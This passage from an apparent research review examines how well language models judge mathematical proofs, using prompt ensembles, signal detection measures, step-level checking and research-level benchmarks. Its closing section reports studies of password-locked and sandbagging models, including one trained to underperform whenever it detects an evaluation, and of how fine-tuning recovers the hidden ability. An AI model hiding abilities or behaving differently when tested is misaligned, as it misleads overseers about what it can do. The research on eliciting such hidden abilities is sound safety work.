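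Mahdavi and colleagues averaged several models, which brings in weaker judges whose errors can outweigh the new information they add. Naik and colleagues avoided this problem by using an ensemble of prompts with a single model, and a search can discard prompts that do badly.

But varied prompts don't always help a single model either. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on 50 olympiad-level problems with numerical answers, choosing each answer by a vote among eight attempts. When all eight attempts used the same prompt, the model solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs. With three mixtures of four different prompts, it solved 40, 40 and 38. The single-prompt runs varied by about 1.7 problems, so these results show no benefit from variety and no clear harm.

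Nitarach explains this by estimating that errors in repeated attempts are already uncorrelated, which would leave nothing for different prompts to improve. The estimate doesn't support this explanation because, for N attempts, its formula gives a correlation of −1/(N − 1) on every problem where some attempts succeed and some fail, regardless of what the model did. With eight attempts, the result is always −0.143. The competition scores are real evidence, but the reason for them is still unknown.

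One possible reason is that wrong numerical answers tend to be scattered, while a judge has only two verdicts to choose from, so its wrong verdicts all agree. When solving, the right answer can therefore win a vote even if only three of eight attempts produce it. Varying the prompts so that a judge errs on different proofs may be more valuable than varying them so that a solver tries different approaches.

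One of the solving results closely parallels the two experiments on judging. Across 20 attempts, gpt-oss-120b produced the right answer at least once for about 45.5 of the 50 problems, but it solved only 39.3 by voting. As with the 137 exposed mistakes, producing a correct answer in at least one attempt is a much weaker achievement than identifying which answer is correct.

How the votes are combined also matters. Mahdavi and colleagues tested only plain averages, but a weighted average can succeed where a plain one fails. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), the open model Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, and other models chose among them. At least one answer was right for 91.9% of the questions. A plain average of ten models' scores picked a right answer 69.1% of the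 time, hardly better than taking the first answer (68.4%). A weighted combination came within 4.2 points of the 91.9%.

The most important difference between the two experiments may be the task. In the experiment by Mahdavi and colleagues, the judge chooses among eight proofs, so it only has to rank them, and becoming stricter with all eight by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. In the one by Naik and colleagues, the judge decides whether to accept a single proof, so it also needs the right threshold for acceptance. Much of the small models' error came from accepting proofs too readily, and an ensemble could correct that without getting any better at telling a good proof from a bad one. That correction would raise balanced accuracy in the experiment by Naik and colleagues but would not change the results in the one by Mahdavi and colleagues.

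## Does the gain come from better reasoning or from a better-placed threshold?

The prompt ensemble's gain could come partly or entirely from making lenient judges stricter. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, can help test this because it has separate measures for how well a judge tells two kinds of case apart and how readily it says yes.

### Discrimination and threshold

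Suppose a judge gives every proof a hidden score for how sound it looks. Correct proofs score higher on average than incorrect ones, but the two groups' scores overlap. The judge accepts every proof that scores above a fixed acceptance threshold. Its discrimination, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations.

Two judges that discriminate equally well can differ by ten points in balanced accuracy. Suppose both have a d′ of 2. The first puts its threshold midway between the average scores of correct and flawed proofs. It accepts 84% of the correct proofs and rejects 84% of the flawed ones, so its balanced accuracy is 84%. The second puts its threshold one unit lower. It accepts 98% of the correct proofs but rejects only half of the flawed ones, so its balanced accuracy is 74%.

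Anyone who knows a judge's two error rates can work backwards to its discrimination:

d′ = z(share of correct proofs accepted) − z(share of flawed proofs accepted)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(98%) is about 2. This makes d′ about 2 − 0 = 2 for the lenient judge and about 1 − (−1) = 2 for the other.

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply this to models deciding whether to use a software tool. On one benchmark, two small models had balanced accuracies of 65% and 64%. One rarely used the tool, even when it should have, and the other used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. The accuracies don't show that the first model needs to use the tool more often and the second less often.

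Proof judges show the same pattern. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, had seven models grade university-level proofs that experts had also graded. Mahdavi and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b on ProofBench with both the Open Proof Corpus (OPC) prompt and the stricter GIMO prompt. The figures below come from their published results or follow from them:

| Judge | Missed errors | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
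|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, university proofs | 40% | 12% | 74% | 1.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, university proofs | 75% | 2% | 61% | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, ProofBench, OPC prompt | 8% | 21% | 85% | 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, ProofBench, GIMO prompt | 0.4% | 74% | 63% | 2.0 |

Within each pair, d′ is nearly the same, but balanced accuracy differs by 13 points in the first pair and 22 in the second. GIMO lowered gpt-oss-120b's balanced accuracy here almost entirely by moving the threshold.

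The formula assumes that scores vary equally within the two groups. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small models on factual questions and found unequal spreads in all of them, with estimated ratios between 0.52 and 0.84. When the spreads differ, moving the threshold is enough to change the calculated d′. A difference in d′ of a few tenths between judges with very different thresholds may therefore come from the thresholds alone.

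### The ensemble reduced both kinds of error

On IMO-GradingBench, the gpt-oss-120b ensemble has a 14% error rate on both correct and flawed proofs, which gives a d′ of 2.16 with the threshold exactly midway between the two distributions. Naik and colleagues plot the model's earlier error rates without stating them, so a precise comparison isn't possible, but they report that both rates fell. Moving the threshold alone would have lowered one rate and raised the other, so the procedure as a whole has become better at telling correct proofs from flawed ones. This holds whether or not the two distributions have equal spreads.

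The threshold doesn't fully explain the original gap between small and frontier models either. Suppose a frontier judge misses 20% of errors and has a false-alarm rate of 10%. If it became more lenient until it missed another 13.3 points, the average gap between the two groups, its false-alarm rate would fall by about 5.5 points, to 4.5%. In the study, the groups' false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points on average. These averages mix several models and prompts, but they suggest that the small models were worse at discriminating as well as more lenient.

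So the ensemble did more than make the model stricter. But that doesn't show that any single call reasoned better, because voting alone can improve discrimination.

### What twelve votes can add

Suppose one call accepts a correct proof 90% of the time and a flawed one 50% of the time, for a balanced accuracy of 70%. The ensemble makes twelve calls and accepts a proof if at least eight of them do. If the calls are independent, it accepts a correct proof 99.6% of the time and a flawed one 19% of the time. Balanced accuracy rises to 90% and d′ from 1.3 to 3.5 with the same model and prompt, because the vote averages out random variation between calls.

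Averaging repeated calls can't remove errors that recur. A judge that always accepts the same half of the flawed proofs and rejects the same tenth of the correct ones still scores 70% with twelve calls.

Real judges fall between these extremes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* uses a standard formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

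Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges' votes are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, twelve votes would be equivalent to 2.3, and no number of votes would be equivalent to more than 2.6. If the correlation were 0.2, twelve votes would be equivalent to 3.8. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

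Using different prompts can help by keeping a judge from repeating the same errors. The judge in the earlier example always accepts the same half of the flawed proofs. If it instead accepted a different, unrelated half with each of twelve prompts, a flawed proof would pass the eight-vote rule only 19% of the time, just as with independent calls. This would happen even though the judge is no better with any one prompt than it was before.

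For the vote to help, the prompts have to expose different errors. If they differ only in strictness, every call compares the same hidden score with a different threshold, and requiring eight acceptances out of twelve is equivalent to using only the prompt with the eighth-lowest threshold. Disagreement between prompts is therefore weak evidence that they expose different errors. Naik and colleagues report that two prompts from their first search, Strict Grader and False Lemma Verifier, disagreed on 51% of the problems, but a strict prompt and a lenient one would also disagree often.

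The control that repeats one prompt twelve times is more informative, because fitting its voting rule to the results allowed some adjustment of its threshold. That adjustment was limited, because if the model accepts a flawed proof in all twelve runs, the only voting rule that rejects it also rejects every other proof. The control therefore can't show how well a single prompt would do if its wording were adjusted to the right strictness.

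### Rejecting a proof on any objection

Under Huang and colleagues' pessimistic rule, a single objection is enough to reject a proof, so repeated runs can catch errors that a judge rarely finds. If one run finds an error a sixth of the time, at least one of twelve independent runs will find it 89% of the time. But the rule works only if false alarms are rare in each run or recur on the same proofs. Even a 1% chance of a false alarm per run becomes an 11% chance of rejecting a correct proof over twelve independent runs.

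The published rates for GPT-5 mini on all of IMO-GradingBench make it possible to separate a change of threshold from a change in discrimination for the progressive version:

| GPT-5 mini | Missed errors | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 34% | 8% | 79% | 1.8 |
| Progressive | 18% | 15% | 83% | 1.9 |

Balanced accuracy rose by 4.4 points. Moving the threshold without changing d′ would have produced about 2.6 of those points. The remaining rise in discrimination is small enough that unequal spreads could explain it.

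These figures probably understate the improvement, because many of the objections counted as false alarms for this model identified critical errors that the graders had missed. This doesn't apply to Qwen3-30B, whose objections were nearly all unfounded.

In these tests, checking a proof with GPT-5 mini cost 0.6 cents for a single run, 7.1 cents for twelve runs and 1.4 cents for the progressive version. With Qwen3-30B, the same three methods cost 0.13, 1.75 and 0.49 cents.

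Huang and colleagues also put the checks inside a loop that solves problems, where an objection has to help the solver repair its proof. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points out of 42 without checking, 17 with twelve whole-proof checks per round, and 22 with progressive checks. The progressive loop used about a quarter fewer tokens than the whole-proof loop. Its higher score is evidence that progressive checks are better at finding errors, because strictness alone doesn't tell a solver what to fix. But there were only six problems, and the researchers graded one final solution per problem for each method, so a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance.

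### What training changed in one judge

Mahdavi and colleagues tested whether better scores on human-graded proofs reflect better mathematical judgment. They used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen3-30B on proofs from the Open Proof Corpus (OPC), one with the lenient OPC prompt and the other with the strict GIMO prompt. They rewarded each version when its verdict matched the human one.

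Training nearly removed the difference between the prompts. On ProofArena, precision rose from 23% to 54% with the OPC prompt and fell from 58% to 50% with the GIMO prompt. With OPC, the model still accepted 95% of the correct proofs, so by this measure it became a much better judge.

A control test used 19 hard competition problems with whole-number answers, with equal numbers of model-written solutions with right and wrong final answers for each problem. A judge can't do well by noticing which problem or model a solution comes from. On this test, training with OPC raised precision only from 60.4% to 62.6%, which is within the variation between runs, while the share of right-answer solutions that the judge accepted fell from 67% to 17%.

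The researchers read the improvement as mainly calibration. In their view, the model had probably learned to recognise proofs with missing justifications and to set a better standard, without reasoning better about the mathematics. The error rates behind their figures for OPC largely support this:

| Test | Stage | Correct accepted | Flawed accepted | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
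| ProofBench | Before training | 91% | 40% | 76% | 1.6 |
| ProofBench | After training | 66% | 7% | 80% | 1.9 |
| Known answers | Before training | 67% | 44% | 62% | 0.6 |
| Known answers | After training | 17% | 10% | 53% | 0.3 |

(For the known-answer problems, "correct" refers only to the final answer.)

On ProofBench, the judge went from lenient to strict. The calculated d′ rose by 0.3, but if the spreads were as unequal as in Cacioli's instruction-tuned models, a threshold shift this large would raise it by about 0.5 even if discrimination stayed the same. On the known-answer problems, d′ fell. If the judge had only raised its threshold there until it accepted 17% of the right-answer solutions, its precision should have risen to about 74%, but it was lower. Its new strictness must therefore have depended largely on something other than whether the answer was right.

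Some of the rejections that this control counts as mistakes may be correct, because a good proof judge should reject a right answer that rests on a bad argument. But more than a third of the accepted solutions had wrong answers, so their arguments must have contained errors. The control can also detect better judges, since gpt-oss-120b had a precision of 86% with the same prompt and no further training. The flat result for the trained model is therefore good evidence that this training run didn't improve its judgment of the mathematics, at least on hard problems.

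### Judging a proof by its appearance

A judge can also do well on human-graded proofs by picking up cues unrelated to the argument. Mahdavi and colleagues tried two crude methods on the test proofs from the Open Proof Corpus. The first was a small neural network that received only an embedding (a list of numbers summarising the text) of each problem and proof. It agreed with the human verdict on 75% of the proofs, compared with 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.

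The second was a rule that can be applied without reading the proof. It labels the proof incorrect if the problem contains the word "triangle". Otherwise, it labels the proof correct only if the text contains three hyphens in a row. The rule scored 65%, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It works because models often got geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, used rows of hyphens to separate sections.

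This shows that the collection rewards surface cues, but not that language models rely on them, though there is some evidence that they do. Ma and colleagues compared o3's grading with and without a reference solution and marking scheme, then inspected the 20 largest disagreements. In 80% of them, a sophisticated presentation hid a fundamental logical error. Gonzalez and colleagues found that two of their judges gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting. The correlations were about 0.16, so typesetting accounts for less than 3% of the variation in those scores, and GPT-5.2 Pro didn't show the effect.

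Such cues are less likely to explain the prompt ensemble's gains. The small network learned from thousands of graded proofs, while the ensemble receives only general written instructions. Naik and colleagues also didn't test the ensemble on the Open Proof Corpus, and its gains carried over to two collections they hadn't used for tuning. One of its prompts does set a different standard for each topic, but in geometry the judge is supposed to be lenient about computation, the opposite of the triangle rule.

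### Evidence that the judges found the errors

A stricter threshold or a surface cue can't explain how a judge identifies the right mistake. In the first experiment by Naik and colleagues, the smaller gpt-oss-20b flagged 137 of the 140 flawed proofs when given the twelve prompts, and its objections matched the labelled mistake in 85.4% of those cases. The prompts were strict, but they didn't lead the models to reject every proof. On the full collection, no single prompt made gpt-oss-120b reject more than 37.3% of the correct proofs.

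This is strong evidence that the models can find these mistakes, but weaker evidence that they miss them by default, because a judge may notice a mistake and not penalize it. In two of the cases that *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes, the judge named the student's key error and still gave too high a score. The study attributes this more to the judge's scoring policy than to its ability to detect errors. A stricter prompt can correct such a judge's verdict without making it better at finding errors.

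Of the two failures that Naik and colleagues found in the small models, one seems to be a failure of reasoning and the other a misplaced threshold. In the first, a judge repeats an invalid inequality and accepts it, so it misses the error. If another prompt leads it to check the step and find the error, its reasoning on that proof has improved. In the second, a judge supplies a missing argument itself. It has in a sense found the gap, so a prompt that forbids such repairs mostly changes what it will accept. Nobody has counted how often each failure occurs, so we don't know how much of the ensemble's gain comes from better checking.

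Better reasoning probably accounts for some of the gain, since varied prompts beat repeated ones and both error rates fell. But much of the difference between individual prompts, and most of what training did for Qwen3-30B, looks like a shift in the threshold for accepting a proof.

### Does moving a threshold bring out an ability?

The same change can help one model and harm another, which is one reason to think the gain doesn't come from better reasoning. Dong and colleagues made models readier to act by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activity, a technique called steering. In one version of Mistral, tool use rose from 37% of cases to 55%, and accuracy fell by about three points. When they trained models to imitate steered copies of themselves, the models' thresholds moved but their discrimination did not change significantly. Accuracy rose for models that had been too cautious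 and fell for those that had been too ready to act. Training on the correct answers did improve discrimination.

A fitted threshold also contains information from the people who graded the proofs. When a researcher adjusts the voting rule until it matches their grades, part of the answer comes from those grades rather than from the model.

On the other hand, a proof judge has to say whether a proof is correct, and a judge that separates good proofs from bad perfectly but accepts them all can't do that. Knowing how much justification mathematicians expect is part of checking proofs. If one fixed prompt gives a model the right standard, and the standard holds on new collections without adjustment, the prompt has reliably elicited the ability to give correct verdicts, though it hasn't revealed an ability to find mistakes the model was missing.

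A threshold shift should therefore count towards the elicitation gap in verdicts, but not as evidence of hidden mathematical skill. To compare that skill in two models, researchers can set both to the same false-alarm rate and compare the errors they miss. Any remaining difference can't be due to one model being stricter.

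## Does prompted checking hold up on harder mathematics?

Most attempts at a hard problem are wrong, which makes a judge's acceptances less trustworthy even if its error rates stay the same. With the twelve-call ensemble, gpt-oss-120b accepted 14% of flawed competition proofs and rejected 14% of correct ones. Suppose it reads 1,000 proofs, of which 100 are correct. At these rates, it accepts 86 correct proofs and 126 flawed ones, so about 59% of the proofs it accepts are flawed. If half the proofs were correct, that share would be 14%.

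Rejecting fewer correct proofs would hardly help. Even if the judge accepted all 100 correct proofs, 56% of the proofs it accepted would still be flawed. For 90% of accepted proofs to be correct, the judge could miss only about 1% of the flawed ones.

The extreme case is the GPT-5 test by Mahdavi and colleagues described earlier, in which none of the 48 proofs was correct. GPT-5 accepted only seven of them, a missed-error rate of 14.6%, but every proof it accepted was wrong. A majority vote over five runs didn't help, which suggests that GPT-5 tended to accept the same proofs each time.

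The checker is more likely to accept a flawed proof when a program keeps generating proofs until one passes. At that missed-error rate, and if the verdicts are independent, it would pass at least one of 24 flawed attempts at a problem 98% of the time.

### Why checking every step can backfire

A judge might miss fewer errors if it had to rule on each step separately. Mahdavi and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b split each ProofBench proof into steps and then judge them one at a time, with the step highlighted. They accepted a proof only if every step passed. The second and last rows below follow from their published figures:

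| | Whole proof | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs accepted | 78.5% | 36.4% |
| Flawed proofs accepted | 8% | 1% |
| Accuracy | 89.1% | 85.1% |
| Share of acceptances that are flawed, if one proof in ten is correct | 48% | 23% |

Accuracy fell because a judge rejects a correct proof if it wrongly rejects even one step. A judge that wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps would accept a correct 20-step proof only 36% of the time. To accept 90% of such proofs, it could reject only about one sound step in 200.

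Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that judging whole proofs works better. It does on their collection, but the last row shows that the stricter method is more trustworthy when correct proofs are rare. However, the stricter method also rejects nearly two thirds of the correct proofs. Later methods try to avoid this while still missing few errors, mostly by having the model recheck its own objections.

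### Strict checking of research proofs

Many AI proofs from late 2026 came with Lean versions, which remove the need for a model judge only if the formal statement correctly expresses the intended theorem. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that AI audits found mistakes in 11 of 50 formal statements that people had already reviewed. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a system that proved a formal version of Erdős Problem 124 that was weaker than the problem Erdős intended.

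Tests of checking prose proofs at research level rely heavily on First Proof, a project in which mathematicians release questions from their own current research. Experts have assessed many of the AI-written answers, so researchers can test judges on real errors.

In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Yifeng Sun used answers to the first ten questions to test a procedure that works as follows:

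1. The model splits the proof into steps that each make one new assertion.
2. For each step, it writes a fuller argument that follows the author's route. It lists the earlier statements the step uses. It also lists every outside theorem, with a proof or precise source and a reason why the theorem applies.
3. It marks the step "verified" if everything on the list has support, "flawed" if it can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference, and "open" otherwise.
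4. It re-examines any step marked "flawed" and reopens it if the objection is only about wording or a standard convention.
5. It returns to the open steps, splitting any that are too coarse. It accepts the proof once it has verified every step. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress in five consecutive attempts.

The test set had 11 correct and 10 flawed proofs. GPT-5.4 judged each proof three times at extra-high effort, and a rejection of a flawed proof counted only if the model also identified an offending step. These are the averages:

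| Method | Correct proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain prompt | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| One strict prompt, reading sentence by sentence | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
| Separate check of each sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Full procedure | 8 | 10 | 18 |

In these results, the simpler methods caught most of the flawed proofs, although the paper says at one point that they "entirely failed" to detect the flawed statements. Only one flawed proof, an answer to the seventh question, went undetected by all three methods in every run.

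The full procedure and the simpler version, which checks each sentence separately, tie at 18. The simpler version also re-examined its objections but didn't have to list premises and sources. Most of the gain over a plain prompt may come from working through the steps and rechecking, while the lists may mainly make the judge stricter. The original abstract says the comparison "demonstrates" that the extra constraints are indispensable. The abstract of the conference version, *Step-Level Elaboration Improves Natural Language Verification of Research-Level Mathematical Proofs*, says only that it "suggests" this, and even that weaker claim is hard to reconcile with a tie.

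The procedure rejected all ten flawed proofs, but its true missed-error rate could still be as high as 26%. The proofs answer at most ten questions, and the three runs add little independent evidence because they reuse the same proofs. In a further test, Yifeng Sun ran the procedure ten times on a shortened version of the proof that had fooled the other methods. It rejected the proof nine times, saying that the bad step contradicted earlier statements. These verdicts were correct but poorly justified, because the step was part of a proof by contradiction, which is meant to reach a contradiction.

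A change of wording may have worked better than any of these methods. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when the prompt asked it to find flaws or nontrivial gaps instead of asking whether the proof was correct. Yifeng Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from First Proof material online. That could well be true, but leaked answers should help under either wording, so comparing the two prompts on Gemini would give some idea of how much the instruction contributed.

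### Rewriting the proof first

Barkallah and colleagues call the modular method described earlier "pseudo-formalization". In this method, a model rewrites a proof as separate modules and then checks each one. After rewriting the proof, the model can compare the new version with the original and repair any differences.

The call that checks a module includes any results the module uses from other modules and treats them as correct, because the procedure checks them elsewhere. A further call, the calibrator, receives all the objections and a description of how strict to be, and determines which objections count. The whole process can run several times, and any remaining objection is enough to reject the proof.

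The rewriting can expose an unstated change in a proof's assumptions. In one competition proof, an early result established that a set could not contain both d and −d. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all the set's nonzero members had the same sign. That does not follow, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The checker identified the difference when it had the earlier result and the lemma's argument side by side.

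Barkallah and colleagues tested checking on research mathematics by collecting 100 papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors had later corrected. With GPT-5.4 mini, the modular method found more of these errors than an ordinary judge and raised fewer objections that matched none of them. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the errors. Some of the unmatched objections may be right, since authors don't always know about or disclose every mistake. But the scoring checked only the location of an error, so a judge could get credit for objecting to the right lemma for the wrong reason.

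These papers have no connection to First Proof, and their errors arose naturally. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a similar benchmark built from authors' corrections and argues that errors inserted on purpose can differ from those that occur in practice.

Barkallah and colleagues also built a smaller test from First Proof's second batch, using referees' reports that explain each error. They kept 16 proofs on which the referees agreed, 13 flawed and three correct, with 24 errors in total. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, one run of the modular method found 66% of the errors and an ordinary judge found 54%. About three quarters of the objections from each method matched a real error. More runs raised the share of errors the modular method found to 71% but barely changed the ordinary judge's share.

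The difference in a single run is about three errors, and three correct proofs are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. GPT-5.5 also compiled the list of errors from the referees' reports and decided which objections matched it, so the model helped grade itself.

### A second look at objections

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports a larger First Proof test of OSVerify, the procedure in which a proposer suggests errors and a validator assesses them. The test used 59 flawed and 35 correct solutions, and allowed at most 5% of the correct ones to be wrongly rejected, which meant one solution. With gpt-oss-120b, a single judge could stay within that limit only by accepting everything. A vote among 16 runs caught 35.9% of the flawed solutions, and OSVerify caught 58.0%. On the Putnam proofs described earlier, OSVerify with the same model had caught 70.4%.

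The procedure still helps on research mathematics, but it leaves many more errors undetected. If one proof in ten were correct, a judge with a 42% missed-error rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would accept about four flawed proofs for every correct one. The researchers deliberately chose a weak model to imitate problems that a model can't reliably handle, so these figures don't describe a frontier model.

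OSVerify's validator can also greatly improve step-by-step checking. On 163 flawed and 37 correct competition proofs, pseudo-formalization alone could avoid rejecting correct proofs only by accepting every proof. With the validator added, it caught 92.6% of the flawed proofs without rejecting any correct one. Another call must therefore have been able to recognise many of its original objections as mistaken or minor.

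Each of the three methods deals differently with the problem that Mahdavi and colleagues found. Yifeng Sun's procedure rechecks a flaw before rejecting the proof, pseudo-formalization leaves the decision to a calibrator that receives every objection, and OSVerify sends each objection to a validator. None of them removes the problem completely. Sun's procedure, for example, still rejected three correct proofs.

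### University mathematics

The largest test above competition level comes from Kong and colleagues, whose benchmark includes 888 proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems, each graded by experts. Eleven models judged the proofs at high or maximum effort, with four responses per proof. The table shows five of them:

| Model | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason | Balanced F1, counting reasons |
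|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 47.9 |

GPT-5.5 had the best balanced F1 on verdicts alone, at 76.0. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 51% of the flawed proofs in this collection, compared with 14% on IMO-GradingBench in the study by Naik and colleagues. Part of that increase comes from how Kong and colleagues chose the proofs. They kept those on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts disagreed, so the collection is harder than a random sample of university-level proofs.

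Leniency again explains much of the difference between models. gpt-oss-120b and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly all the correct proofs but also most of the flawed ones. The prompt ensemble corrected this pattern on competition proofs, so it might help here too, but Naik and colleagues tested it only on those.

### The models of late 2026

Some of the most relevant evidence on newer models comes from case studies of research papers. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that OSVerify reviewed 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem, and that human experts confirmed the mistakes it found. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that every preprint contained a nontrivial mistake that OpenAI's own review had missed, and that the main conclusions survived revision.

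This shows that the procedure can find real errors in demanding papers, but not how often it flags correct steps as errors. It also shows the limits of a yes-or-no verdict in research. A referee would want to know about a repairable mistake, but it could be wrong to reject the result because of it.

A more striking case is an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. In twelve rounds of checking, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify then found one using GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra, and suggested fixes for the three places the error affected. The *Notes* come from a co-author of the proof who also collaborates on OSVerify, and one selected success is weak evidence of how often this happens. But the case does show that an older model with a better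 procedure can find an error that frontier models missed in repeated ordinary checks.

### Missing knowledge or missed scrutiny?

Naik and colleagues thought that the small models mostly had the mathematics they needed for competition proofs but didn't apply it. On harder proofs, a judge may lack the necessary mathematics, and better instructions for checking can't make up for a theorem it never learned.

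Kong and colleagues' error counts suggest that GPT-5.5 scrutinises proofs in university mathematics poorly. Of the 112 flawed proofs it accepted, 99 had errors of reasoning, such as a logical leap or miscalculation, or of structure, such as an incomplete argument. Only one involved an unsupported assumption or misapplied theorem, the category where missing knowledge seems most likely to matter. That count is only suggestive, since such errors may be rare in the collection. But GPT-5.5 made few structural errors when it wrote proofs itself (two of its 94 failures), yet overlooked 25 such errors as a judge. It also rejected 95 correct proofs, 94 of them because it treated harmless omissions or choices of notation as serious faults.

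Missing knowledge seems to matter more in research proofs. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, examined eight First Proof answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model. Every answer relied on an important unjustified claim. In one, the model called a false statement "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and then reasoned correctly from it. In others, it applied real theorems where their conditions weren't met. A judge unaware of those conditions can check every later step without finding an error.

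The proof that fooled the simpler methods in Yifeng Sun's test had a similar flaw. It claimed that a quantity called the compactly supported Euler characteristic always doubles when one space covers another twice, which isn't true in general for the infinite spaces involved. Sun thinks GPT-5.4 didn't know enough to refute this claim easily. The full procedure could reject the proof anyway, because it leaves a step open until the model finds support for it.

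The same rule can also cause false alarms when the model lacks background knowledge. One correct proof relied on a convention that specialists take for granted, that the groups in question are linear (roughly, that matrices can represent them). The model lacked this knowledge and rejected the proof. When Yifeng Sun supplied the convention along with a sketch of the reference solution, the model accepted the proof. The missing convention probably caused the rejection, although the sketch may also have helped change the verdict.

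Supplying one fact at a time would be a cleaner test. If the verdict changes only when the prompt states the missing fact, the model probably lacked it. If the model answers correctly when asked about the disputed claim separately, it had the knowledge but didn't use it while reading the proof. An evaluator could also point to the faulty step without saying what is wrong. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* cites earlier work in which models that couldn't find a reasoning error could often correct it when given its location.

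Changing the procedure while keeping the weights fixed also gives some evidence. If the difference wasn't chance, GPT-5.5 already had the ability to find the three or so extra errors it caught with pseudo-formalization. The errors it missed under both methods are harder to interpret, because it may have lacked the knowledge to find them or needed a still better procedure. Showing the newer models only the faulty step in the Manin draft and asking whether it follows would help separate these two explanations.

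## Can training bring out what prompting leaves hidden?

When a proof judge misses an error under every prompt, it may lack the ability to find the error, or the ability may only be hidden. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by taking a model known to have an ability, training it not to show that ability, and then trying to recover it.

### Models with a known hidden ability

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. The tasks included writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions and explaining bugs in code.

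Greenblatt and colleagues mainly used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further, here on examples of good answers. On tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were hardly better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. They suggest that tasks with long answers need fewer examples because a full written answer contains more information than a choice among a few options and is harder to memorise.

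Training on examples from one branch of mathematics restored performance in the others, even when each branch had its own password. But lower-quality examples from a weaker model often left the locked model far below its hidden level.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to recognise correct answers among the model's own attempts but doesn't need examples. It recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining bugs, but worked less well in mathematics. There, the locked model was imitating a model that solved very few problems, so it produced few correct answers to reward.

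These experiments weren't a fair test of prompting, since the researchers did not specifically design the locks to resist it. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning directly. It tested password-locked models and a second kind made harder to unlock by circuit-breaking, a form of training that disrupts the internal activity behind a behaviour. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds, while steering the models' internal activity did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model.

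The coding result clearly shows prompts failing to bring out an ability that was certainly there. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning was still the most widely adopted method in November 2026.

These artificial models are only a partial analogy for ordinary failures. A password lock simply turns an ability on or off, whereas a judge like gpt-oss-120b may overlook an error for reasons that vary from proof to proof. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained their models to do the hidden task especially well, which may have made the ability easier to recover than one a model has rarely had to use. Timing also mattered in a small artificial task, where models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples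 to unlock as models locked afterwards.

Later researchers have built models without a password. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes one that was trained with reinforcement learning to do badly whenever the prompt contained a sign that it was being evaluated. This is closer to a model hiding its abilities, but still unlike a judge that skims a proof. So these experiments show that fine-tuning can recover abilities that prompts miss, but they don't show that a handful of examples would fix an ordinary proof judge.

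### Telling eliciting from teaching

Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. Researchers know that a locked model had it before the fine-tuning. With an ordinary model, one clue is how much training the improvement took.

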